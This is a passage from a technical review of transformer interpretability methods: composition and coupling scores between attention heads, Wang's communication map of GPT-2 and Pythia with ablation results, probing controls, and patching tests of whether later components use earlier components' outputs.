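| Second | 3 | $3/(3\sqrt5) \approx 0.45$ | 0.2 |
| Third | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fourth | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The receiver's strength of 3 cancels out, so the score depends on the direction in which the receiver reads, not its strength. The average of the last column is 0.25, or one divided by the number of dimensions. More generally, Wang proves that if the sender's and receiver's directions are randomly oriented relative to each other, the expected value of $C^2$ is exactly $1/d$ in a stream of $d$ dimensions. For GPT-2 small that is 1/768, which corresponds to a score of about 0.036.

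Elhage and colleagues applied the score to a small model with two attention layers and no MLPs, subtracting the score expected for random matrices. They found substantial composition only through keys, from one first-layer head to a few second-layer heads, which they identified as induction heads. A software bug caused an error in their original diagram of the scores, which they later corrected. To check the low scores for composition through values, they held all attention patterns fixed and removed the paths that pass through two heads in turn, which had little effect on the loss.

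The score worked less well in larger models. Merullo and colleagues computed it for pairs of heads in GPT-2 small that earlier experiments had shown to interact, and found that these pairs didn't reliably score higher than random heads. They cite other work on larger models that had the same problem.

One likely reason is that the score averages over everything the two heads write and read. Wang gives an equivalent formula that makes this visible:

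$$C^2 = \sum_{k,\ell} p_k\, q_\ell \cos^2\theta_{k\ell}.$$

Here $q_\ell$ is the share of the sender's total squared weight that lies in its $\ell$-th output direction, $p_k$ is the same share for the receiver's $k$-th input direction, and $\theta_{k\ell}$ is the angle between the two directions. Suppose both heads spread their weight equally over 64 directions, the width of a head in GPT-2 small, and that they share one direction exactly while all their other directions are at right angles. Then $C^2 = 1/64 \times 1/64 \approx 0.00024$, far below the chance level of 0.0013, even though the heads have a perfect one-dimensional channel. They would need six shared directions to exceed chance. Merullo and colleagues got much clearer scores after they split the heads' weights into single components.

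### A map of all connections

Wang applied the same formula, under the name "coupling coefficient", to every possible writer and reader in seven models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. The communication map includes heads, neurons, and the matrices through which tokens enter and leave the model. The connections between these components fall into 18 classes, such as head to neuron, and GPT-2 small alone has 633 million candidate connections.

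To compare a pair of heads with chance, Wang calculated how much $C^2$ would vary if one head's directions were rotated at random, and expressed the difference from $1/d$ in standard deviations. The table shows the shares of head pairs at least two standard deviations above and below chance:

| Model | Keys: above / below | Queries: above / below | Values: above / below |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, untrained | 2% / 2% | 2% / 2% | 2% / 2% |
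| GPT-2 small | 55% / 34% | 61% / 27% | 25% / 65% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 84% / 4% | 50% / 10% | 31% / 50% |

Training evidently changes how most heads are oriented toward each other. In Pythia-160m, 61% of key connections and 73% of query connections were above chance after 1,000 training steps, and none were below. Pairs below chance appeared in these two routes between steps 1,000 and 4,000. Wang calls such pairs "avoidant" because their directions are closer to right angles than chance would produce. It is still unclear why the value route has so many avoidant pairs.

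Because so many pairs in a trained model are far from chance, a score "significantly above chance" does little to distinguish a particular pair. The avoidant pairs are still partly connected. Complete separation would have put one pair that Wang examined closely 36 standard deviations below chance, whereas the median avoidant key connection in GPT-2 small is only 8 below.

The results differ for pairs of neurons, whose coupling coefficient is the absolute cosine between the sender's write direction and the receiver's read direction. Most of the 623 million neuron pairs in GPT-2 small are close to chance, but a small minority are far above it. Chance would produce about 14 pairs with a cosine of at least 0.2, but Wang found 140,927. He calls the 2,066 pairs with a cosine of at least 0.5 "wires".

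On ordinary text, the activations of wired neurons had a median absolute correlation of 0.31, compared with 0.03 for random pairs. Wang concludes that the wires aren't dormant, although two neurons that respond to the same property of the text would also be correlated.

### Comparing similar pairs

Chance was too low a bar for choosing which head connections to draw on the map, because nearly half of them would have passed it. Wang therefore compared each connection with others of the same class and the same distance in layers. For instance, one group contains all key connections between heads three layers apart. A connection's standardized score is

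$$z = \frac{C - \text{median}}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}},$$

where MAD is the median absolute deviation, the typical distance of scores in the group from the group's median. The factor 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation.

Suppose two connections both have a raw score of 0.10. The first belongs to a group with a median of 0.05 and a MAD of 0.01, so its standardized score is about 3.4. The second belongs to a group with a median of 0.08 and a MAD of 0.02, so its standardized score is about 0.7. The selection threshold for GPT-2 small was between 2.8 and 3.2, depending on the group, so only the first connection would appear on the map.

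Wang uses medians because a few very strong connections can distort the mean and standard deviation. Redoing the selection with the mean and standard deviation removed 61% of the connections. He also corrects for the large number of comparisons, aiming for at most 5% false discoveries in each class. A false discovery here is a connection whose score is ordinary for its group, so the 5% target doesn't cover connections that carry no messages.

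This procedure selected 1,051 of 28,512 candidate connections between heads in GPT-2 small, or 3.7%. Heads in the first two layers mostly write to many later heads, and heads in the middle and later layers mostly receive. The share of linked pairs rises from 6.4% for heads one layer apart to 12.5% for heads eleven layers apart. Head 4.11 has the highest key coupling into all five induction heads, even though Wang computed the map without using information about which heads were involved in induction.

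Normalizing within groups corrects for what is typical at each distance, but each score still averages over all the directions a pair of heads uses, so normalizing can't recover a narrow channel that the averaging has hidden. Merullo and colleagues found that the inhibition and duplicate-token signals use only one or two dimensions, but they found no such narrow channel in their example of the key route. A signal spread over more directions would be easier to see in a score for whole heads, which may explain why the map recovers the connection from head 4.11 to the induction heads while Merullo and colleagues saw mostly noise.

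### What happened when Wang removed heads

Wang tested the map on in-context copying, the ability that induction heads provide. The model reads 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy of them. The first block is unpredictable, so the drop in loss on the second block measures copying. In GPT-2 small, this drop is 12.40 nats.

A standard algorithm had sorted the heads into five communities with many links inside each. One community of 30 heads contained all five induction heads and two of the three main mover heads. Wang replaced the value information that these heads pass on with its average, so that each head still added a constant vector but nothing that varied with the text. For comparison, he did the same to random sets with equal numbers of heads in each layer:

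| Heads removed | Number | Copying lost | Matched controls (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole community | 30 | 94.7% | 1.9% |
| Five induction heads | 5 | 60.8% | 0.5% |
| Community without the induction heads | 25 | 72.9% | 2.8% |
| Head 4.11 | 1 | 1.9% | 0.1% |
| Remaining heads | 24 | 13.5% | 5.6% |

The community matters much more for copying than the five induction heads alone. Removing either head 4.11 or the remaining 24 heads destroys little copying, but removing them all destroys 72.9% of it, which suggests that they can substitute for one another.

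The result for 4.11 shows the risk of judging a connection by its coupling. No head has a stronger key coupling into the induction heads, but the model copied almost as well without it. Other heads may have compensated for its absence, or the induction heads may depend on it less than its coupling implies, and the coupling coefficient isn't enough to determine which.

The ablation was equally convincing in GPT-2 medium, where removing the community destroyed 93.4% of copying and removing matched controls destroyed 2.0%. The controls were much weaker in some other models. In GPT-Neo-125M, removing random heads from the same layers destroyed 97.1% of copying, almost as much as the 101.3% from removing the community, and Wang treats this model as a caveat instead of as evidence. The community in Pythia-2.8B includes 443 of the model's 1,024 heads, so half of the layer-matched control set had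 to come from the community. Removing random sets of the same size from outside the community destroyed 2.9% of copying, compared with 97.1% for the community.

Wang also ranked neurons by their total coupling into the five induction heads of GPT-2 small. Removing the top 100 reduced copying by less than 1%. Removing the top 1,000, which is 2.7% of all neurons, reduced it by 19.5%, compared with 0.1% for matched random neurons. The top-ranked neurons therefore matter for copying, but their effect is spread over hundreds of them.

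In another experiment, Wang pooled the couplings of all heads to find the directions that most heads use, and deleted two of these from the stream before every layer. This removed 92.3% of copying in GPT-2 small, while deleting two random directions removed 0.2%. Across six models, deleting the shared directions removed between 82% and 96% of copying. However, the loss on ordinary text also rose, by 1.6 nats in GPT-2 small and by 8.1 to 9.7 nats in the Pythia models, so the deletion damaged far more than copying in the Pythia models.

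All these interventions are too broad to test one sender and one receiver. When Wang removes a head, every later component loses that head's output, and when he deletes a direction, he affects every component that writes to or reads from it. The results support the map as a guide to which groups of heads and which directions matter for copying, but they don't test each of the 1,051 connections individually.

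### Possible messages and sent messages

Two components can also be closely aligned in a network that hasn't learned what the alignment is supposed to explain. *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (October 2026) compares networks that did and didn't grok, meaning suddenly begin to generalize long after fitting their training examples. The average cosine between the directions in which attention writes and those from which the MLP reads, where 1 means identical subspaces, was 0.92 in the network that grokked and between 0.84 and 0.95 in those that didn't. The MLP's read and write directions were much less alike, at 0.33, and random subspaces of the same size would give a little under 0.3. The alignment between attention and MLP is therefore well above chance, but it can't distinguish networks that generalize from those that don't.

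In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the weight matrices of a four-layer language model into simple pieces, chosen so that any given input needs only a few of them. In the attention layers, these pieces typically spanned several heads. If this also holds in larger models, a score between two whole heads may cover only part of one computation and mix it with parts of others.

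Bushnaq and colleagues also describe how a piece of the network can have no effect on a particular input, even if its weights would allow one on other inputs. This happens when the piece reads only from directions orthogonal to the activations on that input, so that it receives zero. Two heads can therefore be strongly coupled and still pass no message on a given input, because the coupling coefficient measures what the weights allow and does not depend on which texts the model reads or what the sender writes on them.

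The message input norm has the same limitation for agents. A coupling of exactly zero is more informative, because it means the receiver can't read through that route anything the sender writes. The sender could still affect the receiver indirectly, if a component between them reads the sender's output and writes something the receiver can read.

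## Testing whether a component signals

The weights determine what a component could send. A researcher finds out what it does send by recording its output on actual text and measuring how strongly that output depends on a property of the text. Nearly every component would pass this basic test, so most of the work is finding the right comparisons.

### Running the test

The researcher first specifies the property to test. For head 3.0, it could be whether the name at the current position has occurred before. The inputs have to vary in this property and in as little else as possible. If most of the repeated names were "John" and most of the new ones "Peter", a head that only copied the name would seem to signal repetition. Each name should therefore appear equally often as a repeat and as a new name, in the same sentence frames and at the same token positions. For example, "John and Mary went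 to the store. John gave a drink to" can be paired with "Peter and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to". The researcher compares the head's outputs at the "John" that begins the second sentence, where the token is the same and only the earlier text differs. Swapping the first two names in half of the pairs keeps the result from depending on one word order.

The next step is to record the vector $\Delta_c(i)$ that the head itself adds to the stream at that position and train a probe on it. The usual choice is a linear probe,

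$$\hat p = \sigma(w^\top \Delta_c(i) + b),$$

where $\sigma$ turns a score into a probability between 0 and 1. Training sets $w$ and $b$ on one part of the data, and the researcher measures accuracy on the rest, preferably on sentences with names that did not occur in training.

The probe also gives a lower bound on mutual information. If $L$ is its average logarithmic loss on new inputs, in bits, then

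$$I(X; M) \geq H(X) - L.$$

If half of the names are repeats, and the probe always gives its top answer a probability of 80% and that answer is right 80% of the time, the bound is 0.28 bits, the same as in the earlier two-by-two table. A better probe could raise the bound.

The counting method behind that table works for a neuron, whose message is a single number. But a head's output in GPT-2 small can vary in 64 dimensions, and splitting each into just two bins would produce more than $10^{19}$ cells. Counting also overestimates dependence in small samples. With ten bins and 100 sentences, an output unrelated to repetition would still score about 0.065 bits on average. Shuffling the labels and repeating the calculation shows how large this error is.

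### Why almost everything passes

Lowe and colleagues' definition requires only that a message depend on what the sender observes. A transformer's activations are a deterministic function of the text, so a component meets this requirement unless its output is the same for every text.

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved an even stronger result for the stream as a whole in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*. Under mild assumptions, a randomly initialized transformer will, with probability 1, give different prompts different final states at the last token, and this remains true after any finite number of training steps. They also found no two prompts that shared a state in billions of comparisons on six language models. In principle, the last state therefore determines every property of the prompt, including whether it has an even number of letters. The theorem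 doesn't cover single components, and a head may well write the same vector for many prompts. It also doesn't guarantee that the states differ enough for a simple probe to tell them apart.

Restricting the test to one property makes it harder to pass, but often only slightly. Suppose the stream encodes repetition along one of its 768 dimensions, and a component reads from it in a random direction. As with the randomly oriented heads in the composition score, the expected squared cosine between this direction and the repetition axis is 1/768. The cosine is therefore usually small, but it is nonzero with probability 1.

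How visible the property is to such a random readout depends on how strongly the stream encodes it. Say the sentences with repeated and new names differ by 10 standard deviations along the repetition axis, and the rest of the stream's variation is equally large in all directions:

| What the probe reads | Average share of the squared difference | Difference in standard deviations | Accuracy of the best linear probe |
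|---|---|---|---|
| One random direction | 1/768 | 0.36 | 57% |
| 64 random directions | 1/12 | 2.9 | 93% |
| The whole stream | 1 | 10 | Almost 100% |

With 1,000 sentences, even the difference in the first row would be more than five standard errors from zero. The second row roughly describes an attention head with random value weights that attends to the position where the stream holds the property. A probe on this head's output would classify 93% of the sentences correctly, although the head is in no way adapted to repetition. If the groups differed by only 2 standard deviations, the probe would classify 61% correctly.

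The untrained message output in the matrix games was a random readout of this kind, since it read from a trunk that had already separated the inputs by action. The same thing can happen in many places in a transformer, because once an early layer has written a property to the residual stream, any later component may pick up some of it along with its other inputs.

### What the controls exclude

A useful test has to establish more than dependence, and researchers use different comparisons to rule out different explanations of a high probe score:

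| Control | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The probe or the estimate finds patterns in noise |
| Control task | The probe memorizes labels for individual words |
| Position or plain text as input | Something that accompanies the property gives it away |
| Random projection | Any readout of the same size would do as well |
| Same probe on the component's input | The component passes on what was already there |
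| Untrained network | The architecture and the input suffice without training |

The control task comes from Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They examined probes that predict a word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model built from recurrent networks. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random tag and kept it the same wherever the word occurred. The activations can't contain these tags, so a probe can predict them only by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task:

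| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe is hardly more accurate than the linear one, but it can memorize random tags for most words, so its 97.3% accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Dropout, the most popular way to regularize such probes, didn't reliably improve selectivity.

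Later work questioned what selectivity measures. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is a different kind of problem from the real one, because its ideal solution is pure memorization. For example, "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one tag in the control task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe with 74.48% accuracy on random tags, even though the paper's other experiments had suggested that this probe learned little by itself. To do well on a control task, a probe needs activations that identify the word, so a high score reflects the activations as well as the probe.

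Accuracy also may not show how much effort a probe needs. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (Truong, 2026) cites a comparison by Voita and Titov in which a probe reached 97.5% accuracy on the real labels and 91.9% on random control labels. They also measured description length, the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who has the activations, including the bits for the probe itself. The description length was 85 kilobits for the real labels and 470 kilobits for the random ones.

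Splitting the data by name, as recommended above for head 3.0, makes a control task on names uninformative, because a probe can't predict a random label for a name that never occurred in training. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) warns about this kind of control in a study of whether video-language models represent that they have seen enough of a video to answer a question. Such a control scores at chance whatever the model represents, so it checks the code but isn't evidence for the signal. The study's more demanding comparisons were with baselines that could score above chance. A probe given only brightness, contrast and motion scored between 0.576 and 0.659, where 0.5 is chance, and the weakest result for any model was 0.16 above its own baseline.

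Token position often causes such unintended success. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning would lead to a correct answer when patched into another run. Earlier positions succeeded more often, so a probe could score well just by recognizing position. One control shuffled the labels only among states at the same position, which preserved each position's success rate but removed any other link between states and labels. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), controls on a bracket-matching task also kept the information in position. They averaged between 0.2415 and 0.2432, almost the same as the 0.2423 that position alone allows, while the real probes reached 1.000.

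*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared its probes with several controls. The probes consistently beat shuffled labels and usually beat probes on a random projection of the activations to 64 dimensions. For three of the models, they also did better across most layers than a classifier that saw only which words the scenario contained. This last comparison is the most relevant to signaling, because a head whose output reveals no more than the scenario's words do may only be passing on which words are present.

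A random projection is a natural baseline for a head in GPT-2 small, which reads values through 64 dimensions. The researcher projects the stream at the attended position onto 64 random directions and trains the same probe. One draw isn't enough because random readouts vary. In the example with a single random direction, the average cosine gave 57% accuracy, but one draw in twenty would give 64% or more. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) found that its two controls, random labels and random directions, differed more in their spread than in their averages, so it expressed results relative to each control's own spread.

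Running the same probe on the component's input tests whether the component contributes anything. A component's output can't contain information that its inputs lack, so an ideal probe would never do better on the output, but a linear probe can if the component has turned a nonlinear code into a linear one. An attention head can also contribute by moving information between positions, so it's best to compare its output with the residual stream at the position where it writes. If a probe can already detect repetition at the second "John" just before layer 3, head 3.0 may be adding a second copy of that information.

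Comparison with an untrained network can show that a probe's success doesn't depend on training. A S, Ranasinghe and Tam (2025), in *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery*, probed a network that builds molecules and found that they could predict properties such as size, polarity and drug-likeness from its activations. Probes on a network with the same architecture and random weights did essentially as well on all the properties they tested, with a difference of at most 0.005 for drug-likeness. They concluded that the probes detected the atoms' descriptions in the input and the way the architecture combines them, not chemical knowledge from training.

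Training may have changed a component even if a probe is about as accurate on an untrained one. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe reached 96.6% on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on an untrained recurrent network that received ELMo's word vectors. Its selectivity was 31.4 for the trained layer and 20.6 for the untrained one, which suggests that it relied less on word identity in the trained layer. A signal that wasn't learned still counts as a signal under the definition, and later components may have learned to use it.

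### Signals that the task does not need

A signal that passes these controls may still be a by-product, as a well-known experiment on older networks showed. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another. They selected 69,652 training pairs in which the main verb of both sentences was in the past tense. Tense can't help a network with these pairs because it never varies. They built a similar set with only singular subjects and another with only singular objects, and trained comparison networks on equally large samples of ordinary pairs.

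They then froze the networks and trained probes to predict tense and number on sentences that varied in both. The table gives the accuracy for one of their recurrent architectures, where always guessing the same answer would score 50%:

| Word vectors at the start | Property during training | Tense | Subject number | Object number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | Constant | 82.8% | 78.8% | 75.5% |
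| Pretrained | Varied | 82.9% | 79.5% | 76.1% |
| Random | Constant | 63.1% | 69.1% | 63.8% |
| Random | Varied | 63.8% | 68.5% | 63.9% |

The probes were about as accurate whether or not the property could help with the task. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors, but the probes did better than chance even without them. The rule for selecting past-tense sentences agreed with the probing benchmark's own labels only 89% of the time, so some present-tense sentences probably remained.

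A synthetic version of the experiment avoided this problem. The inputs were strings of the letters a and b, and the task was to decide whether two strings began with the same letter. Ravichander and colleagues inserted a "c" at a random place in half the strings. The "c" was irrelevant to the answer, but a probe could detect it well above chance. Shrinking the network lowered the probe's accuracy without affecting accuracy on the task, so spare capacity may be one reason networks keep information the task doesn't require.

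*What do your logits know?* (Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in transformers. Vision-language models answered in one word whether a certain object was present in a computer-generated scene of three to ten objects. A linear probe on the hidden states of Qwen3-VL-8B estimated the number of other objects with an average error of 0.60, compared with 2.00 for the baseline. A probe given only the model's scores for "yes" and "no" had an error of 1.78, so hardly any of this information was visible in the answer itself. With several hundred of the model's highest token scores, the error fell to 0.84.

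These models had learned to answer many kinds of questions about images, including some that require counting. The object count was irrelevant to this prompt but useful for those other questions, whereas Ravichander and colleagues made a property useless throughout training on their task. Both experiments tested whole representations instead of single components, but they still make it likely that many components' outputs correlate with properties that no later component uses. Only an intervention can identify which ones.

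### Signals that the test misses

A linear probe can miss a nonlinear code completely. For example, a head might write two numbers, each either 1 or −1, that have the same sign exactly when the name is a repeat. If all four combinations are equally common, neither number alone helps predict whether the name is a repeat, and logistic regression, the standard linear probe, ends up with weights of zero. A small network with a hidden layer can get every case right.

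When a linear probe fails, adding a hidden layer is a sensible way to check for a nonlinear code. In one part of *Refit the Probe*, a linear probe scored only 0.560 on a transformer's second layer and a probe with a hidden layer scored 0.525, so a nonlinear code was unlikely to explain the low score. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) sets thresholds in advance for such a check. It counts a property as decodable if the nonlinear probe's top ten guesses include the right answer for at least 10% of new inputs, and if this share is at least 5 percentage points higher than for a control probe with random labels. The second condition matters most for tasks with few possible answers, where ten guesses would often include the right one by luck.

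The information may also be spread over several positions. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) used probes to predict DeepSeek-R1's final answers to multiple-choice questions from its activations while it was still reasoning. The best linear probe was right 31.85% of the time, hardly better than the 28.24% from a control trained on random labels. A probe that combined activations from many tokens reached 87.98%. Someone who tried only the linear probe might have concluded that the activations held almost no information about the answer.

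Signals can be spread over components in the same way. Suppose that 100 neurons each separate repeated from new names by 0.36 standard deviations and that their noise is independent. A probe on any one of them would be right 57% of the time, but a probe on all 100 would be right 96% of the time. If single components score low, researchers can test groups of them, but they will no longer know which component sends the message.

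Ravichander and colleagues suggest that a negative probing result can be more meaningful than a positive one, because a network can't use information that is absent. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, however, lists inferring a property's absence from low probe accuracy as an inappropriate use of probing. The value of a negative result depends on what the test could have detected. Truong estimated this in a different setting by adding artificial signals of known strength to the data. A researcher can do the same with a head's recorded outputs, for instance by adding a small vector whenever the name is a repeat, and report the weakest signal the probe detects.

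These checks don't help with properties that nobody thought to test. Researchers first believed that the induction heads in the running example signaled position, and only an analysis of the heads' features pointed to the word "and". In such a case, a probe for position can succeed because position and the word "and" are correlated, or fail if the sentences separate them. Neither result would reveal the better description. A failed probe is therefore evidence against only one property, at one position and for one type of code. To conclude that a component doesn't signal at all, a researcher would have to show that its output is constant.

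## Testing whether a later component listens

The researcher now has to intervene on head 3.0's output, because probing it doesn't show what head 7.9 does with it. The causal influence of communication (CIC), which measures listening between agents, needs only a few changes to work for components.

### From agents to components

An agent's policy takes an observation and a message as separate inputs. A component takes in one vector, but because the stream is a sum, the researcher can divide that vector into the sender's write $m$ and everything else, the context $c$. The test then has five steps:

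1. Run the model on a sentence $t$ and record the receiver's context $c_t$.
2. Run it on $K$ other sentences and record the sender's writes $m_1, \dots, m_K$.
3. Put each of these writes in place of the original one in the receiver's input, leaving $c_t$ as it was.
4. Compare the receiver's responses to the $K$ writes within this sentence.
5. Repeat for many sentences and average.

If the response is where an attention head attends, the attention weights at a position already form a probability distribution, so the formula for CIC hardly changes:

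$$\mathrm{CIC} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}\sum_{j} A_{tk}(j)\,\ln\frac{A_{tk}(j)}{\bar A_t(j)}.$$

Here $A_{tk}(j)$ is the weight on position $j$ in sentence $t$ with write $m_k$ inserted, and $\bar A_t(j)$ is its average over the $K$ writes. All writes count equally because the sender is deterministic.

If a mover head puts 0.8 of its attention on "Mary" and 0.2 on "John" after one write, and the reverse after another, its average attention is 0.5 on each name, and the score is $0.8 \ln 1.6 + 0.2 \ln 0.4 \approx 0.193$ nats. A head that switched its attention completely from one name to the other would score $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$ nats, the maximum for two writes.

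Mutual information breaks down when the response is a vector, such as what head 7.9 writes at "to". Two writes that change this vector only in the sixth decimal place still produce two distinct responses, so the score is at its maximum. A distance is more useful:

$$D = \frac{1}{TK}\sum_{t}\sum_{k}\lVert r(m_k, c_t) - r(m_t, c_t)\rVert,$$

where $r$ is the receiver's response and $m_t$ the sender's original write. Dividing $D$ by the amount that 7.9's output normally varies between sentences makes it easier to interpret.

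### Why the averaging comes last

A small example shows what can go wrong if the researcher pools the contexts first. Let the message and the context each be one bit, independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, and let the response be $m$ XOR $c$, which is 1 if the two bits differ and 0 if they match:

| Context $c$ | Message $m$ | Response $r$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
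| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Pooled over contexts, each of the four combinations of message and response has a probability of 1/4, exactly what independence would give. Every logarithm is $\ln 1$, so the mutual information is 0. With $c$ fixed at 0, only two combinations occur, each with a probability of 1/2, and the mutual information is

$$2 \times \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1/2}{1/2 \times 1/2} = \ln 2 \approx 0.693 \text{ nats}.$$

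The result for $c = 1$ is the same, so the average over contexts is also 0.693. The receiver responds to every change in the message, but the pooled measure misses all of it, just as instantaneous coordination did in the matrix games.

Interventions can have the same problem. Changing $m$ from 0 to 1 raises the response by 1 in one context and lowers it by 1 in the other, so the average change is zero. A researcher who patches an activation in hundreds of sentences and reports the mean change in some score can therefore miss a strong response. Averaging the absolute changes avoids this.

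An experimenter can also miss the response by copying too much. If they copy the receiver's whole input from a run with $m = 1$ and $c = 1$ into a run with $m = 0$ and $c = 0$, both bits change and the response stays at 0. This is another reason to treat only the sender's write as the message.

In real models, the context that matters can be as simple as word order. Franco and colleagues compared sentences like "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to" with sentences that begin "Mary and John" instead. Mover head 9.9 of GPT-2 small received markedly different signals in the two cases, at the same token. In Pythia-160M, the circuits varied more with the exact wording than with the order of the names. A researcher should look at such groups separately before averaging over them.

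### What to put in place of the message

Many experiments replace the sender's write with zeros or with its average instead of a write from another input. These replacements answer different questions:

| Replacement | What a response shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | The receiver depends on something in the sender's output | Whether it responds to anything that varies |
| The sender's average output | The receiver depends on how this output differs from the average | Whether it would respond to any write the sender actually produces |
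| Output from a random other input | The receiver responds to some difference between real writes | Which difference matters |
| Output from an input that differs in one property | The receiver responds to what that property changes in the write | Whether it responds to other changes |

Replacing a component's output with zeros is the riskiest choice. A neuron that adds the same vector to the residual stream on every text conveys nothing, but later components were trained with that vector present, and removing it may disrupt them. Replacing the neuron's output with its average, or with its output on another text, would change nothing, which is the right result when there is no message. Lowe and colleagues gave a similar warning about blanking the channel between agents.

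The average can also be a vector the head never writes. If a head writes one vector for repeated names and the opposite vector for new ones, and both cases are equally common, the average is zero.

If the replacement output comes from another input, it is at least something the sender can produce, although it may not fit the new context. The sentence pair from the signaling test is a good source for head 3.0. The researcher takes the head's output at "John" from the text where the name is new and inserts it at "John" in the text where the name is a repeat. Output from a different sentence frame could bring along information about another name or position, and head 7.9 might respond to that.

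### One path or all paths

Whole-activation patching changes head 3.0's output where it enters the residual stream, so the change reaches every later component. Head 7.9 may then behave differently only because a head in layer 5 read the changed output and changed its own output in response. The experiment therefore shows that 3.0 affects 7.9, but not that 7.9 reads 3.0's output directly.

Path patching replaces the sender's message $m_t$ with $m_k$ only in the receiver's input, which becomes $x - m_t + m_k$. The replacement can be restricted further to the input used for the queries, keys or values. A response then means that the receiver reads the sender's output directly, but a lack of response doesn't rule out an indirect effect.

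Franco and Crovella tried both kinds of intervention on GPT-2 small in 2024. They took the part of a sender's output that lay in the directions relevant to a particular receiver and subtracted it either from the stream or only from that receiver's input. They also tried adding it a second time. For connections into mover head 10.0, both kinds of intervention changed how much more likely the model was to predict "Mary" than "John".

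Changing only the receiver's input sometimes had a larger effect than changing the signal in the stream, presumably because other components modified the signal when the experimenters changed it in the stream. In other cases it had a smaller effect, presumably because several receivers used the same signal. When Franco and Crovella removed all the traced signals of heads 0.9 and 0.11 from the stream, the model did much worse at the task. Removing them only from the receivers' inputs had a smaller effect, which Franco and Crovella took as a sign that the model had redundant paths.

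### The receiver's response or the model's answer

These experiments recorded the model's answer, a common choice because it shows whether a connection matters for the task. The answer is a less direct test of listening, because other components can change it or compensate for the receiver's response.

In *Causal Head Gating* (2025), Nam and colleagues intervene on whole heads and score the model's prediction of the next token. Their method learns a gate for each head that can reduce its output, and classifies the head as facilitating the task, interfering with it or irrelevant to it. These labels don't show whether a particular later component uses the head's output. They also aren't fixed properties of the heads, because the study found that a head's role depends on its interactions with other heads.

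*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) shows how much compensation can matter. In this experiment at Anthropic, the researchers changed what certain heads of the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model read and observed its prediction. They had to intervene on roughly 3 to 10% of the heads to change the prediction, but on fewer than half as many when they held the attention patterns of all other heads fixed. They suspect that when one head stops attending to a token, a later head starts to. An experimenter who changed a single head's input and looked only at the prediction could have concluded that the head wasn't listening.

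The best practice is to record both the receiver's response and the model's answer.

### How large a response has to be

A response of exactly zero is rare. For the value route, with the attention weights and the normalization held fixed, replacing $m_t$ with $m_k$ changes the receiver's output by

$$A_{ij}\,W_O W_V (m_k - m_t).$$

This is zero only if the receiver doesn't attend to the position at all or the change lies entirely outside the directions it reads. A head in GPT-2 small reads 64 of the stream's 768 dimensions, so on average a twelfth of the squared length of a random change falls within those 64. If the change has length 3, the part the head reads typically has length 0.87.

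Normalization can produce a response in the receiver even if the sender and receiver share no directions, because it rescales the whole stream to a standard size. Suppose the stream has length 10 and the sender's write has length 3 and is at right angles to the rest. Removing the write shortens the stream to $\sqrt{100 - 9} \approx 9.54$, so normalization makes everything else about 4.8% larger than before. If the receiver's scores for two positions were 8 and 6, they become 8.39 and 6.29 (ignoring bias terms), and the attention weight on the first position rises from 0.881 to 0.891.

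The researcher therefore compares the receiver's response to the real replacement with its responses to random vectors of the same length as $m_k - m_t$, each added to its input at the same position. If the real replacement changes 7.9's output by 2.4, and none of 200 random vectors changes it by more than 0.8, then 7.9 is unusually sensitive to what 3.0 writes. To exclude the effect of rescaling, the researcher can repeat the test with the normalization factor held at its original value.

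Random vectors can be too weak a control, because most of them point in directions that the model seldom uses. A stricter control is the difference between another component's outputs on the same two sentences, scaled to the same length.

Franco and Crovella's 2024 control used random directions that the receiver reads but that their method hadn't selected. They matched the number of directions but not the length of the change. Their method selects the directions that contribute most to the attention score, so the random changes may have been smaller, which could explain part of the difference in effect.

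### Splitting an attention score by direction

For attention heads, a researcher can also calculate which parts of the input produce a response. The score for a pair of positions is a product of two vectors and a matrix, so it splits into a sum as soon as the matrix or the vectors do. One way to split the matrix is the singular value decomposition, which writes it as

$$W_{QK} = \sum_k \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^\top.$$

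Each term pairs one direction on the query side, $u_k$, with one on the key side, $v_k$, and has a strength $\sigma_k$. The score then becomes

$$\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}\; s_{ij} = \sum_k (x_i^\top u_k)\,\sigma_k\,(v_k^\top x_j).$$

A term is large only if both positions have a substantial component in the matching directions. In this example with three terms, the strongest pair contributes very little:

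| Term | Query side | Strength | Key side | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 10 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 24.0 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | −0.2 | −1.2 |

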